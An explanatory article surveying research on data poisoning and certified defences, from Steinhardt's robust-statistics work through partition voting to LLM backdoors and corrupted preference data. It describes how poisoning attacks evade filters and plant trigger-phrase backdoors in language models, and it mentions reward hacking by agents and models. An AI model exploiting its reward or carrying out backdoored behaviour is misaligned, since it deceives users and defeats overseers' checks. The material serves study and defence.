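An attack counted as successful only if it worked against all five defences. With 3% poison, the error of a support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset, where the poison was about 124 emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so all five defences would have passed a test against known attacks. The results also agree with the certificates. The error hardly changed on MNIST-1-7 but rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, which has weaker certificates.

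The main lesson for defenders is that an attacker can coordinate corrupted points so that each looks normal. Anomaly detectors work well on independent errors, such as sensor faults, but can miss these points. Looking for points with high loss can also fail, because the damaged model may fit the corrupted points well. Stronger regularization, which limits the influence of any single point, often increased the damage. It left the model less able to fit the corrupted minority and the honest majority at the same time, so it fit the honest points less well.

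Koh, Steinhardt and Liang doubted that better anomaly detectors would solve the problem. Even with a perfect model of the honest distribution, a defender cannot prevent an attacker from shifting the mean of high-dimensional Gaussian data, as in the 10,000-dimensional example of the first section. They saw more promise in limiting each point's influence on the learner. If a learner could directly minimize the number of training errors, 3% poison could add only about 3 percentage points to the training error, but this minimization is computationally hard in general.

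The attacker had several advantages, including knowledge of the test set and the exact training procedure, though a defence that depends on the attacker not knowing such things offers no guarantee. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the attacks still worked against most of the filters, but the loss-based filter prevented much of the damage. The corrupted emails and reviews were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable text, so a human reader might have noticed them.

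### Filtering on gradients

The theory of robust estimation suggests a different kind of filter. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, a paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, apply eigenvector filtering to the points' gradients instead of the points themselves. A point's gradient shows in which direction, and how strongly, it pulls on the model's parameters. Sever works with any standard training method:

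1. Train the model on all the remaining data.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Score each point as in the eigenvector filter, by its squared gradient along the direction of largest variance.
4. Remove the points with the highest scores and return to step 1.

This works because the gradients must cancel out at the fitted parameters. Suppose that 1% of the data is corrupted and that the honest points' average gradient has length g. If g is large, the model fits the honest data poorly. To cancel the honest gradients, the corrupted points must have an average gradient of length 99g in the opposite direction, which makes the variance along that direction at least 99g². So if the variance is at most σ² in every direction, g is at most about σ/10. For a corrupted share ε, the same calculation gives an error of order σ√ε, regardless of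 the number of parameters.

The paper's theorem assumes that the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for all parameters under consideration, and allows the adversary to replace honest points. For convex losses, it implies that the excess loss is at most of order σr√ε, where r is the radius of the region containing the parameters. The ellipse algorithm of the previous section also covers general convex losses, but it requires solving a large semidefinite program. Sever adds little more than an eigenvector computation to each round of ordinary training.

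On the Enron data with 1% poison, Sever's error was at most 7.3% against attacks generated with the method of Koh and colleagues. The worst-case errors of the alternative defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%, and the error without poison was 3%. With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues traced this result to six of the 48 attacks, in which some corrupted points were classified correctly at first. These points had zero gradient, so Sever could not detect them until it had removed others and retrained. The original experiment had used two rounds of filtering, and adding a third reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

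They also tested Sever on a regression problem from drug discovery, with 410 features. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. Most of the alternatives did worse than no filtering, because they mainly discarded clean points and so increased the share of poisoned points in the remaining data.

These experiments favour Sever in some respects. The researchers used the true amount of poison to set the number of points to remove, but a defender would have to guess that amount. They also did not optimize the spam attacks against Sever itself, although they reported the worst result from many settings. This falls short of the standard set by the stronger-attacks study, and Koh, Steinhardt and Liang suggested attacking Sever directly as future work. The theorem covers unknown attacks, but it assumes that gradients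 from clean data have no direction of large variance, and real datasets often have a few. For neural networks, it guarantees only that Sever finds a point where small changes to the parameters would bring little improvement, and the model there may still be poor.

### Certificates for neural networks

The leading certificates for neural networks do not depend on analysing the training process. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, uses a fixed rule to assign each training point to one of k parts based only on the point's content. The learner trains a separate network on each part, and the networks vote on every prediction. Adding or removing one training point affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

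Suppose 50 networks classify an image, with 35 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. If an attacker turns 12 of the "cat" votes into "dog" votes, "cat" still wins by 23 to 22. Adding up to 12 points to the training set therefore cannot change the prediction. Likewise, if the training set already contains up to 12 added points, removing them would not change the prediction. The certificate doesn't require a clean copy of the data, a convex loss or any assumption about the distribution of the honest data, so unlike the 2017 certificates, it applies to a deployed model.

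The drawback is that each network sees only a small part of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With 50 parts, the vote was right on 70% of test images. For 46% of test images, it was certified to stay right even if an attacker added or removed up to 10 training points, or 0.02% of the training set. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, but the share certified against 20 changes rose from 19% to 34%.

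Wang and colleagues improved the certificates by letting the parts overlap. Each point then influences several networks, but some of these may already vote for the attacker's preferred class, and the attacker gains nothing from corrupting them. This raised the share of test images certified against 10 changes from 46% to 50%, but required training 1,600 networks instead of 50. These certificates treat every test image separately, whereas the 2017 certificates bound the average directly. An attacker may be able to change either of two predictions but not both, so the average accuracy under attack can be higher than the certified share.

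Counting votes in this way assumes that one corrupted point is always enough to change a network's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many wrong labels it would take to change each network's vote, and from this the fewest that could change the majority. On CIFAR-10 with 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images withstood at least 219 changed labels. With 1,000 parts, the figure was 173, so splitting the data further made the guarantee weaker. A single network trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's results had stopped at 500.

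The method relies on a known equivalence between extremely wide neural networks and kernel methods, which make predictions from weighted similarities to the training points. With strong enough regularization, every training point gets the same weight, and a prediction becomes a vote among the training labels, each counted in proportion to how similar its image is to the test image. It is then easy to count how many labels an attacker would have to change to change the prediction. An exact method from 2025 could handle only a few hundred training points. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues assume that the attacker can change labels but not images, and their certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Their CIFAR-10 classifier is also linear and uses features that another network learned from unlabelled images, so it is much like the convex models of 2017, with features that the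 attacker cannot change.

Voting works badly when there is little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who can corrupt both the labels and the links in a network of connected items. The smaller datasets could be divided into only about ten parts, and the method could certify hardly any predictions against even one corrupted label or link.

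In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models. They divided 50,000 example calls to software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, to make the models choose a different valid tool call. The maximum possible with 500 votes is 250, so the models were almost unanimous in such cases. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3, though enough processors working in parallel could remove the delay.

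Longer text is harder to certify, because changing one token (a word or part of a word) can affect everything after it. When Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts, ordinary vote counting guaranteed that, on average, the first six tokens of one model's response would stay the same if an attacker changed one example. With nine changed examples, the average fell to half a token. Guaranteeing only that the models will not produce a particular harmful response is easier, and this guarantee held for about nine tokens against nine changed examples. All these certificates cover only fine-tuning data. The copies share a pretrained model, so corrupted pretraining data could affect every vote.

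## The case that this work is groundwork for AI safety

Steinhardt's interest in guarantees came from a broader concern about AI safety. In June 2015, a year before his first papers on corrupted data, he published an essay for other researchers, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He thought that even the AI systems of 2015 deserved as much safety engineering as a bridge, and that in the long term AI probably deserves further precautions.

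### From bridges to threat models

An engineer can tie a bridge's safety to a few well-understood properties, such as tensile strength. Steinhardt argued that machine learning had nothing comparable. Researchers knew that a model would work on data from the distribution it was trained on, but they knew little about how it would perform on other data. One of his examples was a program for recognising names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a superficially similar dataset.

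Steinhardt's long-term worry was an AI that outperforms people in nearly every domain, acquires a lot of power and pursues too narrow a goal. He thought this would be hard to prevent because a system can detect false beliefs when its predictions fail, but may never encounter anything that contradicts wrong values. He proposed research on learning values, learning from indirect evidence, formal verification, transparency and assessing specific risks, and expected much of it to improve existing systems too.

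Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement. Two months later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), Steinhardt said that computer scientists could do this only for low-level requirements, such as a number staying within a certain range. They lacked the mathematics to state broader requirements about the real world.

Formal guarantees are possible for learning from corrupted data. The resilience theorem specifies what the honest data must be like, how much data the adversary may add, and how large the error can then be. On his Stanford page, Steinhardt listed provable security alongside "machine learning with contracts", where a contract is a formal promise about a model's behaviour that holds across many input distributions, so that users can rely on it without knowing which dataset the model was trained on.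 Charikar and colleagues also thought theoretical guarantees were especially important for learning systems that must perform well when an adversary controls some of the data.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda that Steinhardt wrote with Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, gives reasons for starting safety work early. It cites an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. It also argues that flaws in safety methods take time to find, as they do in mathematical proofs. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for years before someone found the mistake.

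The argument is that powerful systems will need guarantees that hold even against failures nobody has foreseen, that the field has few tools for stating or proving such guarantees, and that researchers can start building these tools by working on corrupted data. This argument is assembled from texts written over six years, and the link from corrupted data to the long-term risks is mostly implicit in them.

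### Corrupted data in the safety agendas

In the 2015 essay, Steinhardt wrote that people are often wrong about what they value, so training data in which they label their values would probably contain systematic errors. The essay never mentions poisoned data, and this remark about teaching values to machines is the closest it comes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Steinhardt co-wrote, is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. It uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, disable its own vision so that it finds no mess, throw out valuables because its owners can't check every decision, experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office. Data poisoning is not one of the five. The paper puts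 attacks on learning systems under "security", in a list of related problems, and cites an early paper by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar on dishonest crowd workers.

Steinhardt's theory has most in common with their discussion of the last problem, in which a model receives inputs unlike its training data. They wrote that most models have a very brittle implicit contract, because good performance is guaranteed only if the training and test distributions are identical. One remedy they considered was to make assumptions about only part of the distribution. In linear regression, for example, if the noise averages zero for every input, the best parameters stay the same even if the inputs change, however the noise is otherwise distributed.

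Resilience also requires few assumptions, since it restricts the honest data and assumes nothing about the rest. But it addresses a different failure. Robust estimation protects a model from bad training points, and its guarantees cover only performance on the honest distribution, so a model can have a perfect guarantee of this kind and still fail in an unfamiliar building.

By 2021, poisoning was more prominent, in the form of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a face recognition system that opens a door for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. An attacker could plant a backdoor by posting a few poisoned images or pieces of code online, where developers collect training data, and the backdoor could then spread from one compromised model to many others built from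 it.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" discussed backdoors under monitoring, while its section on robustness dealt mainly with rare events and attacks on finished models. Its proposals for backdoors were to detect poisoned data, scan models for hidden behaviour and repair affected models. They did not include worst-case bounds like the 2017 certificates.

The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, both concerned with AI risk, nevertheless helped fund the papers on corrupted data. Steinhardt was also a science adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2015 and later a part-time consultant there.

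### Steinhardt's later agenda

After his doctorate, Steinhardt turned increasingly to the objectives models are trained on and how to inspect models. Imbue's 2021 podcast page, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, lists his research directions as robustness, reward specification and reward hacking, and scalable alignment. In *Aligning Massive Models*, a February 2023 talk, Steinhardt concentrated on getting systems to conform to their designers' intended goals, and tried to connect failures of current systems with those that people fear from future ones. FAR.AI's profile of him lists a March 2023 paper on the "tuned lens", a tool that translates the activity in each layer of a language model into a prediction of the next word, so that researchers can see how the prediction develops from layer to layer.

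His expectations about AI also changed. In 2015, he did not think it would soon outperform people in essentially every domain. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he writes that AI could automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades.

At Transluce, he and his colleagues use AI models to investigate other models. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), they trained models to find prompts that draw out a specified behaviour, and computed a lower bound on how often it occurs. The 2017 work on certificates produced both attacks and upper bounds, and the newer method corresponds to the attacks. It can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe.

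### Backdoors and average error

The 2017 certificates limit a model's average error, which a backdoor hardly changes. If one honest input in a million contains the trigger, getting every such input wrong raises the model's error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. Steinhardt and colleagues deliberately set aside attacks on particular inputs and studied attacks that make the model worse for everyone, which they compared to denial of service.

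The same gap appears in guarantees for linear regression. If w* is the best parameter vector for the honest data, another vector w has an excess squared loss of

(w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*),

where Σ holds the average products of the honest inputs' features. If a feature is always zero in the honest data, its row and column in Σ are zero, so its coefficient can take any value without affecting the loss. An attacker can set this coefficient with a few training points that contain the feature, and later use the feature as a trigger. A guarantee on the loss, however tight, allows this.

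Robust statistics has still helped to detect backdoors. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry (2018) applied eigenvector filtering to a neural network's internal representations. Suppose an attacker adds cat pictures with a small trigger to the training set and labels them "dog". To fit these labels, the network has to respond strongly to the trigger, so its representations of the poisoned pictures tend to be shifted in a common direction from those of real dogs. Tran and his co-authors trained a network on all the data, found the direction in which the representations in each class varied most, removed the pictures furthest out along it, and retrained. In most of their tests, the filtering removed nearly all of the poisoned pictures.

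The variance formula from the first section shows when this works. If 5% of a class is poisoned and the poison is shifted by r standard deviations, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × r² to the variance in that direction. For r = 10, this is 4.75, which is easy to detect against an honest variance of 1. For r = 3 it is only 0.43, and if honest dog pictures have a variance of 2 in some other direction, the filter will pick that direction instead. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by first robustly estimating the honest covariance and rescaling the representations so that honest pictures vary equally in all directions. With enough data, the filter can then detect even the weaker shift.

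This is a good reply to the objection that the theory has nothing to offer against backdoors, but the method provides no certificate. A network may not represent poisoned pictures differently enough from clean ones for them to be detected. Qi, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, 2023) designed poisoned data that largely suppresses the difference, much as Koh and colleagues had adapted their attacks to sanitization filters.

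### A near-constant number of documents

The theory measures an attacker's strength as a share of the data, which can be misleading for large language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained these models from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more text, and mixed in documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, and the number needed was also nearly constant when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data.

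If each poisoned document has 1,000 tokens, 250 documents make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, whereas in mean estimation, an error bound of order √ε, where ε is the corrupted fraction, would shrink by a factor of about 6.6 between the two.

These results are consistent with the theorems, but the theorems don't limit this kind of harm. Clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so every document that does is poisoned, however large the dataset is. For the behaviour the attacker cares about, the corrupted share is always 100%. More clean text of the same kind doesn't change this, and neither do the verified points of semi-verified learning, unless some of them happen to contain the trigger.

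A defender can instead count corrupted documents, as in the voting certificates of the previous section. Withstanding 250 of them takes at least 501 models, even if the vote is unanimous, and each model must be trained on a separate part of the data. Splitting the largest dataset this way leaves about 520 million tokens per model. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The guarantee would therefore require giving up most of what makes a large model useful.

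Adding clean data might even make a backdoor attack stronger. If the clean examples contrast with the poisoned ones, the model could learn to misbehave only when the trigger is present. More clean data lowers ε and improves the bound in the corruption game, but a backdoored model may become more dangerous even as ε falls.

Screening the data more carefully may not solve the problem either, since harmful training data might look harmless enough to pass. This possibility favours Steinhardt's general approach, which limits how far corrupted points can move the answer without having to identify them. A similar method for language models would therefore be valuable.

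### Misalignment without tampering

A model can also become dangerous when nobody has tampered with its training data. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a badly chosen objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent in a boat racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats, even though its reward was not corrupted. When no data is corrupted (ε = 0), robust estimation guarantees only that the learner finds what the data indicates, which in this case is the wrong goal.

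Generalization can fail in a similar way. A digital assistant may have learned how to book flights with a credit card and still choose the wrong destination. Removing outliers from its training data would not help if the data never showed which destinations people wanted.

The best reply is that the theory covers more than tampering. Charikar and colleagues allow the untrusted points to be biased or arbitrary as well as malicious. If one annotator in ten misunderstands the instructions, their labels count as corrupted data, and the guarantees apply even though there is no attacker. Since Steinhardt expected data about values to contain systematic errors, this broader coverage is probably the closest link between his mathematics and his original worry.

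The methods in the earlier sections work only if some annotators get the answer right. If all the annotators prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the data contains no honest points in the theory's sense, and every method will learn the shared preference. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt's results on small shifts to all the data are somewhat more relevant, because when the bias is small they can limit the error, though not eliminate it.

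Optimization makes even rare errors important. Many developers train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one response in 1,000. If a system generates 1,000 responses and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks an overrated one is about 63%. The reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the system will do.

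Hendrycks and colleagues argued that learned reward functions need to withstand adversaries, since training a model to maximize a reward function also trains it to exploit the function's errors. The adversary here is the model being trained, which attacks through its outputs, whereas Steinhardt's adversary attacks through the training data. His theorems don't cover this case, but researchers may still be able to use his method of specifying what the adversary can do and trying to bound the damage. They would have to prove new theorems about a system that is much harder to analyze.

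### Learning from corrupted preferences

The most direct continuation of the theory concerns the human comparisons used to train reward models. In the standard model, an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward to be learned. An adversary who corrupts the comparisons can shift the estimate of r, and with it the behaviour of any model trained to maximize r.

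Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an adversary corrupt a share ε of the comparisons. Their method keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the data, allowing for the corruption, and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. This resembles the ellipse algorithm, which also narrows the possibilities without choosing one. The guarantees depend on how well the comparisons cover the behaviour of good policies.

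Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, reduced the problem to logistic regression, assuming that rewards are linear in known features. They also considered annotators whose labels are randomly flipped to protect their privacy, and found that corruption after the flipping is harder to handle than corruption before it, because the learner has to correct for the flipping. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the average signal halves, so the learner has to double it. This restores the original influence of labels that an adversary corrupted before the flipping, but doubles the influence of labels corrupted afterwards.

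An attacker can also concentrate on one topic. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them about a certain medical question, and annotators prefer the accurate answer to that question 80% of the time. An attacker who adds 1,000 comparisons favouring the inaccurate answer controls only about 1% of the dataset. But the accurate answer is now preferred in just 800 of the 2,000 comparisons on that question, or 40%, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons will score the inaccurate answer higher.

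Verified data is useful here because the attacker has to corrupt a topic that honest annotators also cover. If the developer collects 21 verified comparisons on the medical question, there is about a 99.9% chance that most of them will favour the accurate answer. But it is hard to know which topics to check, since a developer can't collect verified comparisons for every question a model might be asked.
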